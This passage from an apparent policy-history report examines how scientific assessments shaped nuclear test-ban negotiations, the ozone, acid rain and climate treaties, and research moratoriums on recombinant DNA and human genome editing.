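On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes as expected might resemble an explosion of a given size. If so, the Geneva system would meet its 90 per cent standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress to expect 700 to 3,000 doubtful events a year at five kilotons. These estimates also rested on little data, since only two of the eight underground shots had produced usable seismic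 records.

Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the American military, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a big enough underground cavity might shrink its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, because the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently. This muffling is known as decoupling. An American panel thought a tenfold cut in the apparent yield was more likely. But according to the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, nobody was likely to prove or disprove the engineering within a year, and even several years of work might not settle it.

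The Soviets asked why a government that wanted a ban would spend money on ways around it. They also refused to consider the Hardtack data, because the Americans had not used the type of seismometer that the 1958 experts had specified. A second group of experts met late in 1959 and argued over which stations to count. Seismic waves are weak in a band roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from their source. The Americans included stations in that band, which made the explosions look smaller and so made more earthquakes look like explosions, while the Soviets wanted to leave those stations out. Each delegation's statistics suited its government, much as Sarewitz would expect. The group failed to agree on a joint statement, and the three delegations attached separate views to a record of the proceedings.

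The American estimate was far too pessimistic. By the early 1970s, seismologists put the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion at about zero a year, compared with Romney's 100 to 500. The first-movement method that the experts relied on in 1958 had proved very unreliable, but researchers had found a better one, based on the fact that explosions produce much weaker waves along the Earth's surface than earthquakes that shake its interior equally hard. Richards and Zavales conclude that the Geneva system would have performed far better than its designers expected.

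When the American and Soviet governments agreed on a limit for underground tests in 1960, they knew little about what they were negotiating. The Americans proposed to ban tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, and the Soviets accepted that figure but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. American experts linked magnitude *m* to yield *Y*, in kilotons, by the formula *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*. For *m* = 4.75, log *Y* is 0.85 ÷ ⅔, or about 1.28, so the limit seemed to allow tests of up to 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave a different formula for each test site.

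| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American estimate, 1960: 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y* | 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | about 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet site, published 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 2.5 kilotons |

The same limit would have let the Americans test bombs about four times as large as the Soviets could. This is a fairly pure case of Young's veil of uncertainty, which did make the number easier to accept. It also shows the risk of writing a rule in a unit that nobody yet understands, since a treaty on those terms might have caused a bitter quarrel once the Soviets discovered the difference.

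### The moratorium, Cuba and the 1963 treaty

The moratorium that began with the negotiations held for nearly three years without a treaty or control posts. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union started its largest test series ever, which included a 58-megaton bomb and had obviously taken a long time to prepare. It cited French tests and the Berlin crisis as its reasons. Scoville had been right that Moscow would resume testing openly. An American panel later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium, so weapons work had continued without explosions.

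The treaty that followed had been on offer for years. In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning tests only in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres, and Khrushchev vehemently rejected the idea. The Western powers offered a similar ban in August 1962, this time including space, and the Soviets turned it down because it allowed underground tests. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted, and negotiators in Moscow took ten days to agree on a text virtually identical to the 1962 draft.

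Experts from both blocs had agreed since 1958 that tests in the air and the sea were easy to detect, so a new finding can't explain why Khrushchev rejected a partial test ban in 1959 and accepted one in 1963. Richards and Zavales point to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which convinced both governments that they needed better relations. They also note that fallout had risen sharply after the recent tests, and that American strategy was turning towards strikes on Soviet weapons, which reduced the need for very large warheads and therefore for atmospheric tests.

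The scientific work helps explain why the treaty banned tests where monitoring looked easy and left out underground tests, where it looked hard. Outer space was an exception. In 1962 an American panel judged that tests there would be difficult to detect, but the treaty banned them anyway. It had no verification provisions, so each government would rely on its own instruments. How good monitoring had to be depended on how much each government minded being cheated, and both seem to have minded less about space.

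The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for an extensive underground testing programme in return for their support. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

### From trial networks to a treaty in limbo

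In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a Group of Scientific Experts, which would work out how countries could pool their seismic data. The group's mandate was limited to detection and excluded negotiating a ban. Governments contributed stations to three large trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995, and the last grew into the monitoring network for the 1996 test-ban treaty. The group had been preparing for nearly two decades when multilateral negotiations began in 1994.

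Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in August 1985, but the Reagan administration declined to join in. In July 1986, American seismologists working privately with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, began setting up three stations around the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, write that this openness had a dramatic effect in the House of Representatives. In August 1986, the House voted to halt all but the smallest American tests for as long as the Soviets did the same. Winning over the Senate took six more years, and the resulting 1992 law also required the government to negotiate a complete ban. The three physicists helped run these projects, so their estimate of the effect should be discounted somewhat, especially since the Cold War ended during those six years.

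Negotiators in Geneva had a text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by August 1996 but could not adopt it under the conference's consensus rule. The UN General Assembly adopted it by a vote on 10 September, a route that IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) calls unusual for a disarmament treaty. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and as of late 2026 nine of them have not. The nine, listed in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), are the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed or ratified; and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In all, 179 states have ratified the treaty.

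States have mostly behaved as if the treaty were in force. There have been fewer than a dozen nuclear tests in three decades, after more than 2,000 before that. Von Hippel and colleagues count North Korea as the only nuclear-armed state that has failed to comply since 1998. But late in 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, and ordered the Pentagon to start tests "on an equal basis". Russia said it would resume testing only if the United States did so first, according to WTOP News' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

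The monitoring network has fared better than political support for the treaty. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty organisation, told Chernenko, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that more than 90 per cent of the planned 337 facilities are ready. Russia finished the last of its 32 in December 2023, shortly after withdrawing its ratification, and still sends the data to Vienna. Russia and China are now accused of conducting small tests. Von Hippel and colleagues find no published evidence against Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence against China. An inspection might help settle the matter. About 250 experts rehearsed one in Namibia in November 2026, but they can't carry out a real one until the treaty takes effect.

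### Pugwash and the dispute over how much scientists mattered

The Pugwash conferences took their name from the village in Nova Scotia where about thirty scientists from East and West first met in 1957, in answer to a manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell. Participants usually avoided publicity. They were supposed to attend as individuals, but many had official ties. At times the American group kept in close touch with the White House so that foreign colleagues would take it seriously, and the Chinese government controlled its delegation. American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism.

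Ideas also reached governments through those ties. In 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London suggested monitoring underground tests with sealed automatic stations, known as black boxes. By November the Soviet government was proposing them in the official talks, and it soon named three possible sites. The Americans wanted more stations, as well as inspections, so this part of the negotiation failed. The 1963 treaty did not need black boxes, but the proposal is a well-documented example of a Pugwash idea entering a government's position.

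The scholarly case for the scientists' influence is stronger on missile defence than on nuclear testing. Adler traces how American experts came to believe that defences against missiles could make nuclear war more likely, how their government adopted the idea as the basis for negotiation, and how it spread to the Soviet Union and into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But that is a different treaty, and the experts influenced it by first convincing their own side rather than through a joint study with rivals.

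Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, applied a similar argument to testing. Abrams (2001), in *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's book of the same name, finds a strong case that networks of scientists and doctors influenced Khrushchev's approach to the test ban and Gorbachev's moratorium. The evidence includes papers from Soviet archives that few earlier writers had seen. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Evangelista describes one of these papers, a 1972 report by the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, as particularly valuable. The head of the group was trying to persuade the government to keep supporting it, so he had good reason to make its influence look large. In the same forum, Clavarino suggests that historians still need to evaluate Pugwash's effect on states' military policies. Popular accounts are less careful. For example,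 Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an essay on an unofficial AI dialogue inspired by Pugwash, credits Pugwash with influence on the 1963 treaty and several others without offering evidence.

Sceptics focus on what governments wanted from talks. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states often negotiate over arms to gain an advantage, so talks alone don't show that they are cooperating. The test ban files offer some support for this. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records an argument that if the talks had to fail, failing over controls would look better to the public than failing over the link to wider disarmament. Expert talks may even have made one government less willing to stop testing. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles passed on a theory, reported in Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop*, that the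 Geneva conference had reduced the Soviets' interest in stopping by showing them how far behind they were in nuclear weapons. This was only a theory, but it describes what we would expect if states negotiate for advantage.

The Cuban missile crisis is the better explanation for the timing of the 1963 treaty. It can't be the whole explanation, because the crisis did not produce a ban on underground tests, which Kennedy and Khrushchev both apparently wanted. Scientists' doubts about monitoring, which were based on incorrect estimates, stood in the way. The largest effect of expert advice in 1963 may therefore have been to help block a wider treaty.

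### What the monitoring work could settle

On the four tests, the record improves with time but never becomes a clean success.

| Process | Agreed finding? | Change of position? | Rule? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Yes, though the part on underground tests lasted under five months | Yes, the Soviets accepted foreign observers and the principle of inspection | No, only a voluntary moratorium | Until August 1961 |
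| Treaty of 1963 | Used the 1958 finding on air and sea | Yes, but mainly after Cuba | Yes | Broadly, with testing moved underground |
| Treaty of 1996 | Yes, on a shared monitoring network | Yes, the nuclear powers stopped testing, though for many reasons | Adopted but not in force | Since 1998, by all but North Korea |

The science did not settle the dispute over inspections. In 1960 the Americans wanted to inspect 30 per cent of unidentified seismic events, which they expected to mean about 20 visits a year in the Soviet Union. Better records then showed that the country had far fewer earthquakes than the Americans had thought, and by 1962 they expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year above magnitude 4.75. Inspecting 30 per cent of those would take three to five visits. Khrushchev was offering two or three, and Kennedy was asking for eight to ten.

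Washington had by then dropped the magnitude limit and wanted to catch smaller explosions too, so the comparison is a little unfair to Kennedy. Even so, research had removed most of the original gap, and the two governments didn't close the rest. Seismologists could estimate how many events would look suspicious, but they had no special knowledge of how many visits would deter cheating or how many a government afraid of spies would tolerate. The Soviets had already fought over who would staff the control posts, and according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*, they objected to international crews even in India, Sweden and Mexico.

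By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the Americans had asked for in 1963, even without the Geneva network. A treaty banning underground tests took almost thirty more years. The technical objection had been real, but removing it was not enough to produce a ban. According to Richards and Zavales, governments returned to the question briefly in the late 1970s and then left it until 1994.

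## How did scientific assessments feed into rules on ozone, acid rain and climate?

The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 sat in national delegations and worked under instructions from their governments. Environmental assessments usually separate scientists from diplomats more clearly. Governments, or a panel acting for them, decide what a report covers and often nominate its authors. The authors then review published research, circulate drafts and answer comments from outside experts.

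The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) sponsor a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, has published the timetable for the 2026 edition. The process began in 2024 with a discussion paper sent to scientists for comment. The authors had to write two full drafts, send the second to outside reviewers in April 2026, and cite only papers that journals had accepted by June. A panel was then due to spend a week in July going through the executive summary in Geneva. Scientists settle that text themselves, without the line-by-line approval by governments that the climate panel, the IPCC, requires.

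### Why governments use some assessments and ignore others

A report can go through all these stages and change nothing. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, introduced a book of case studies on why this happens, which they edited with Nancy Dickson. Their team had expected a report's influence to depend on its contents and scientific credibility. Halfway through the research, they decided that credibility was only one of three conditions. An assessment's intended users must also find it relevant to their decisions and believe that the process was fair and took their concerns into account. An assessment that fails any of these conditions will probably have little influence, and meeting all three does not guarantee that it will have any.

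Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet, as when a panel gives up some expertise to include people whom governments trust. Different users also judge the same work differently. Global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in rich countries, partly because these problems ranked low on its national agenda. In Zimbabwe, some farmers planned their planting around rainfall forecasts based on El Niño, and others ignored them. The case study on acid rain in Central and Eastern Europe found that assessments gained influence there largely because of changes in politics rather than changes in the assessments.

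Clark and colleagues present these ideas as propositions for others to test. Testing them is difficult because, after a report fails, it is easy to say that its users must have thought it irrelevant or unfair.

### Ozone: workshops before bargaining

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978. The public then lost interest, according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, although the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1982 that production at 1977 levels would eventually destroy 5 to 7 per cent of the world's ozone.

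Early negotiations over an international limit on CFCs stalled. One camp wanted every country to ban their use in spray cans, while the European Community wanted every country to cap production capacity. Each side had already adopted the measure it proposed. In March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention, a framework convention (a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves specific limits to later protocols). It committed states to share research but did not limit CFCs.

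At the last moment the United States and its allies also secured a separate resolution, which European industry opposed. An essay from Central College (2019) quotes its terms from a book by Richard Benedick, who became the chief American negotiator. UNEP was to reopen negotiations and aim for a binding protocol by 1987, but first it had to hold a workshop to develop "a more common understanding" of the problem. Governments had therefore set a target date for a binding rule while the question the workshop would discuss was still open.

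UNEP held the workshop in two parts, in Rome in May 1986 and in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. UNEP's *Workshop on the Control of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1986) records Benedick telling experts from 26 countries at Leesburg that they were there to exchange views, not to negotiate. They still spent most of the week on possible rules and on what each would cost and do to the ozone layer. Stephen Seidel of the US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that if the whole world adopted the European cap, 7 per cent of the ozone would still be gone by 2050 and 14 per cent by 2075. His colleague John Hoffman pointed out that 84 per cent of the CFC-11 released in 1987 would still be in the air in 2000. Just keeping concentrations steady would require an 85 per cent cut in emissions.

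The experts also worked on defining the quantity to be regulated. In a paper, Ingrid Kokeritz proposed regulating each country's use, calculated as production plus imports minus exports. Someone suggested calling this "consumption" because "use" had confused people, and the eventual treaty limited both production and consumption in this sense. As with the definition of a reportable nuclear accident, negotiators could adopt a concept that experts had already debated.

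Benedick, who chaired the Leesburg meeting, ended it by listing seven areas of agreement. One was that nearly all countries thought the risks serious enough to justify controls. The list reflected only his personal views as chair, since the workshop was not meant to produce a consensus. The scientific finding had a firmer basis in *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a three-volume assessment that about 150 scientists from several countries had spent more than a year writing.

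Formal negotiations opened in December 1986 and finished in Montreal nine months later. The Montreal Protocol originally required a 50 per cent cut in five major CFCs from their 1986 levels, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

### How much of the ozone treaty was due to the science?

In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that a shared body of data and analysis had been the prerequisite for a political solution. As chief negotiator and workshop chair, Benedick had some stake in that view. According to the same testimony, the science was far from settled in 1987. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the available readings of ultraviolet radiation at ground level had fallen. Governments had agreed on a description of a risk, with large uncertainties, but had no proof of harm.

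The ozone hole can't explain why governments decided to negotiate, though it is a popular rival explanation. British scientists reported in May 1985, two months after the Vienna resolution, that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. At Leesburg the American scientist Robert Watson advised participants to leave the hole out of their thinking about a treaty for a year or two, until researchers understood it, and then to review the rules. The hole surely added to the sense of urgency, but its clearest effect came later, when new measurements tied it to CFCs. The first of these came out about two weeks after governments signed the protocol.

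American interests probably explain more of the push for a treaty. Hoffman estimated that a 1 per cent loss of ozone would cause 20,000 more skin cancer cases a year in the United States. American companies had also cut their capacity to make the two main CFCs by about 30 per cent, while European companies had not, so a worldwide limit would hurt the Europeans more. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American producers and users announced it would accept international controls. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) credits the Leesburg workshop with helping to win over sceptical industries. That is plausible, but the companies also faced an American law that let the government regulate CFCs without conclusive proof of harm.

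Some officials in the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position in the 1987 ozone negotiations. Records published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that the president's Council of Economic Advisers influenced the cabinet debate more than earlier accounts suggested, and that Reagan gave handwritten guidance for the talks. A joint assessment could not have settled that argument, because it was within one government and partly about economics.

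The European Community moved further from its starting position. Benedick describes company executives sitting on its members' delegations, and an official negotiating instruction typed on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. At one session, several delegations wanted the treaty to restrict trade with countries outside it, but the Community proposed only to study the idea, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to Multiple Recipients*. Asking for more study was a way to delay a rule, even in a process that had begun with study. The final treaty did restrict such trade.

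Substitutes for CFCs also mattered, but they explain the later tightening better than the first cut. Benedick says that the best technology available in 1987 could not meet the protocol's targets. Once the treaty made it certain that the CFC market would shrink, companies had a reason to invest in alternatives, and they found them sooner and more cheaply than anyone had predicted. One replacement, for cleaning circuit boards, came from citrus fruit.

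Negotiators soon tightened the rules, meeting in London in 1990 to extend them to more chemicals and create a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, as the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The fund addressed a complaint an Indian diplomat had made to Benedick, that ozone was a rich man's problem and needed a rich man's solution. Governments later agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. By 2021, world consumption of ozone-depleting substances had fallen to 1.35 per cent of its 1986 level, according to *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*.

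Compliance has not been perfect. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, warned that unexpected emissions of several CFCs and other gases were undermining the treaty. Some substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to amend the protocol again to phase them down. Still, every country has ratified the original treaty. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone over Antarctica is expected to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 if current policies continue.

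### Acid rain and a model both blocs could trust

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and other pollutants dissolve in cloud droplets, often far from the power station that released them. In 1979, governments on both sides of the Iron Curtain signed a framework convention on air pollution that crosses borders. A joint monitoring programme, EMEP, combined measurements from across Europe with weather models to estimate how much of each country's sulphur landed in other countries, which made it hard for a government to deny that its pollution crossed borders.

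The first rule on sulphur required little more science than the finding that pollution crossed borders. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30 per cent by 1993, and all of them complied. The percentage was the same for every country and was not based on how much acid a given lake or forest could stand. Governments chose it without agreeing on what it would protect, which counts against a strong reading of the claim by Pouget and colleagues that a shared scientific picture was necessary for such agreements.

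The next rule relied much more on science. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, describe RAINS, a computer model they helped develop at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. One part estimated each country's emissions and the cost of reducing them, another calculated where the wind would carry the pollution, and a third estimated the damage where it fell. Negotiators could use the model to estimate a policy's effects or to search for the cheapest way to reach a chosen environmental goal.

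The goals relied on the idea of a critical load, which is the most acid an ecosystem can take in each year without long-term damage. Limestone soils neutralise acid and have high critical loads, while granite soils have low ones. A made-up example shows why this changed the negotiations. Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur, and 10 per cent of A's and 2 per cent of B's fall on a lake with a critical load of 6 units. The lake then gets 12 units. If both countries halve their emissions, it gets 5 from A and 1 from B, so cutting 100 units in total protects it. If A alone cuts 60 units, the lake gets 4 from A and 2 from B. This protects the lake equally well with 40 fewer units of cuts, but A has to make all of them.

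Negotiators had been planning a uniform 60 per cent cut in sulphur emissions. In 1992 they asked IIASA to compare several alternatives, including one in which 7 per cent of ecosystems would receive more sulphur than their critical load, down from 30 per cent in 1990. With small changes, that option became the basis of the sulphur protocol that 33 governments signed in Oslo in 1994. Hordijk and Amann estimated the saving over equal cuts at several billion euros a year.

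Young's veil of uncertainty can't explain why governments accepted unequal cuts, since the model showed each country what it would have to pay. Hordijk and Amann think trust in the model was essential. IIASA got its money from scientific organisations in both East and West, and its researchers came from many countries. The researchers also went through the input data with each government separately and published the data. *The use of critical loads in emission reduction agreements in Europe* adds that the maps of critical loads used each country's own data where these existed. This fits the three conditions well: the model answered questions negotiators were asking, the science was good, and every government could check how it had been treated.

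It also fits the order Sarewitz recommends, in which people choose the goal through politics and then use science to work out how to reach it. The model could not determine how much damage governments should accept. The treaty also does not account for the whole improvement. Sulphur dioxide emissions in Europe fell by more than 60 per cent over about two decades, but part of the long decline came from changes in the kinds of energy Europe used, and heavy industry in the East shrank after communism collapsed.

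Negotiators had been working with the RAINS model for years by 1999, when they used it again for the Gothenburg Protocol. The protocol dealt with four pollutants together because each contributed to several kinds of damage.

### Climate: strong findings and weaker rules

Scientists discussed global warming at meetings in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985, and governments founded the IPCC in 1988. In the book that Clark and colleagues introduced, Wendy Torrance asks why the 1985 meeting changed climate politics when earlier assessments had not, and finds that political circumstances mattered as well as the assessment's contents.

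People supported an intergovernmental panel for opposite reasons. Benedick recommended one in 1987 because he believed governments would respect findings from a larger and more diverse group of scientists. Some officials in Washington who usually opposed environmental policy liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science, an outcome environmental groups feared. In 2005, Benedick thought experience had largely proved the optimists right.

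Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) offers the IPCC as a precedent for AI. The IPCC has produced agreed findings. Its first report came out in 1990, and governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in 1992. Its second, in 1995, found evidence of a "discernible" human influence on the climate, and the Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997. This sequence suggests that the reports helped start negotiations, but not that they determined what governments would accept.

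Kyoto set binding limits on emissions for developed countries only. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Most of the countries that stayed in met their targets, but global emissions kept rising. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–15 December 2018* (2018) recounts that in 2011 governments gave negotiators a mandate to reach an agreement "with legal force" by 2015 that would apply to all countries. The resulting Paris Agreement requires each country to submit a pledge and update it regularly, but each country decides what to promise and is not legally bound to achieve it.

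### Three questions from Fiji

The Paris system depends on governments raising their pledges over time. New or updated pledges were due in 2020, but the first formal review of collective progress would not come until 2023. UNFCCC's *Talanoa Dialogue*, a set of slides from the convention's secretariat, gives this timing as one reason for holding a special dialogue in 2018. The Fijian presidency of the climate talks modelled the dialogue on talanoa, a Pacific tradition of sharing stories to build empathy and trust. All participants would discuss the same three questions: where are we, where do we want to go, and how do we get there?

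Few processes have been led so purely by questions, and many people took part. UNFCCC (2018) counted 473 written contributions, including 44 from governments or groups of governments, which covered 156 parties to the convention. Among the other 429, civil society groups and researchers sent the most. Down To Earth's *COP24* (2018), an Indian magazine's report on that year's climate conference in Katowice, Poland, adds that organisers held more than 90 events.

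Halfway through the process, *Dialogue de Talanoa*, an analysis from the French research institute IDDRI, observed that the dialogue's design could hardly lead to anything more precise than a general call for stronger action. It proposed judging the dialogue by whether the empathy turned into better pledges by 2020. In December the Fijian and Polish presidencies issued a two-page call for action, which Down To Earth described as a moral appeal with no legal character. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019) shows that governments as a whole gave it no more weight than that. They took note of the dialogue's results and invited one another to consider them.

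By the end of 2020 only 75 parties, with about 30 per cent of the world's emissions, had submitted new or updated pledges. Most of the others followed in 2021. The pandemic explains some of the delay, but even the pledges that arrived on time are weak evidence that the dialogue worked, because governments had already set the 2020 deadline in Paris in 2015. Researchers found that very little was known about how governments prepare their pledges. The dialogue may have encouraged some ministers, but nobody has shown that it changed a pledge.

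On the four tests, the Talanoa Dialogue repeated what the IPCC and others had already found, that existing efforts were inadequate. It led to no traceable change of position and no rule, though it had no mandate to negotiate one. The same conference adopted a detailed rulebook for the Paris Agreement, ending three years of separate negotiations, according to C2ES (2018), an American climate policy centre. The negotiators still had to put off the rules on carbon markets for another year.

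### Why the results were so different

On ozone, acid rain and climate, scientists from rival countries agreed on the main facts, and governments began with a framework convention. But the limits that followed differed greatly.

| | Ozone | Acid rain | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Large at first sight, but substitutes proved cheap | Large, though RAINS found ways to reduce it | Affects almost every part of the economy |
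| Actors | A few producing companies and countries | About 33 governments, nearly all in Europe | Nearly every government |
| Opposed interests | CFC producers, who could sell substitutes | Countries asked to cut more than others | Fossil fuel producers, and rich and poor countries over who should pay |
| Agreed finding? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change of position? | Yes, notably by the European Community | Yes, from equal to unequal cuts | Some, mostly towards pledges that each country chooses |
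| Rule? | Yes, and governments tightened it | Yes, in 1985 and 1994 | Binding limits for some under Kyoto, binding procedures under Paris |
| Kept? | Mostly | Yes for the 1985 cut, and emissions fell sharply after 1994 | Mostly by those who stayed in Kyoto, while global emissions rose |

Climate has had by far the most scientific assessment of the three but has the weakest limits, so a lack of agreed findings can't be the main reason those limits are weak. Limits were easier to adopt for ozone than for climate because they cost less, involved fewer actors and faced weaker opposition. With only three cases, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. The acid rain case suggests that a large group of countries can adopt costly rules, even across a Cold War divide, but most of those countries were neighbours and many were suffering from the pollution themselves.

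Opponents also differed in what they stood to lose. Companies that made CFCs could switch to making replacements, and the treaty created demand for them. Coal mines and oil-exporting states can't switch as easily. This may be the most useful comparison for anyone hoping to repeat the success on ozone, because even a fair and credible assessment can't provide the losers with a new business.

Framework conventions helped governments keep talking when they could not yet agree on limits, and let them add rules later without starting again. The first limits came two and a half years after the framework convention for ozone, six years after it for acid rain and five years after it for climate. Governments replaced the climate approach 18 years after setting those first limits. The ozone negotiators had a target date for a binding text before their workshops began, so someone had to decide what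 to do with the workshops' answers. The Talanoa Dialogue on climate could only inform pledges that governments would write for themselves. However, a deadline alone would not have made fossil fuels as easy to replace as CFCs.

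## Can risky work be paused while the questions are studied?

An interim moratorium pauses an activity while researchers study its risks. It is meant to avoid what happened with CFCs, which factories went on making while governments studied the ozone layer. Biologists have tried moratoriums on recombinant DNA, heritable genome editing and mirror-image organisms. How well each one worked depended a good deal on what would end it and who could punish violations.

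### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Their usual host, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. An escaped strain with genes from a cancer virus might spread among people, and nobody knew how likely that was.

In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking researchers to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and ones that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The group also wanted an international conference to assess the hazards. The conference met in February 1975, so the full halt lasted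 only about seven months.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed". That can only be a claim about open research, because nobody had any means of checking for secret work. Soviet scientists came to the conference, and in those same years their government was setting up a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

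About 150 scientists and some lawyers attended the conference at Asilomar, on the California coast. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, June 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead, provided that scientists built containment into the design of every experiment and matched it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed cabinet or a laboratory with restricted access, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Swapping genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature required little more than ordinary care, while work with animal viruses required much more. The statement recommended postponing a few experiments, including those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

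The participants admitted that their estimates of the risks differed, but they could still agree on precautions, much as Sunstein's judges can agree on a sentence without sharing a theory of punishment. Because containment was matched to risk, the rules could also change with the evidence without anyone debating the principle again.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines on this model. Scientists who ignored them could lose their grants. Most laboratories complied, but there were breaches. In 1977, for example, it came out that a San Francisco team working on the insulin gene had used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH certified it. NIH began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, as the feared hazards did not appear.

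Compliance was unusually easy. Few laboratories had the materials and skills for the work, and the scientists who signed the letter included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so hardly anyone was losing money. Researchers also depended on a few public agencies. Two of these, NIH and the National Science Foundation, paid for the conference, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The NIH guidelines never bound private companies, although many early companies chose to follow them.

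The organisers had limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Journalists attended, but nobody represented the public. These limits probably helped the scientists reach agreement in under four days, but people later raised the questions that had been left out. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a board of local residents had reviewed them. The residents let the work proceed with a few extra precautions.

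### Human genome editing

From 2012, a technique called CRISPR made it much cheaper and easier to change a chosen stretch of DNA. Changes to an embryo, egg or sperm can pass to later generations, so people treat this heritable editing differently from editing a patient's cells. In December 2015, after a Chinese team had edited human embryos that could not develop into babies, the American national academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit in Washington. The organisers supported laboratory research but concluded that using heritable editing in patients would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

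The organisers did not say whose consensus would count or how to measure it. They set no deadline, and no international body had the power to grant or refuse permission. Scientists could also disagree about whether the conditions still applied. In 2017 a committee of the American academies accepted that trials might be allowed for serious diseases under strict oversight, and no longer made broad societal consensus a precondition.

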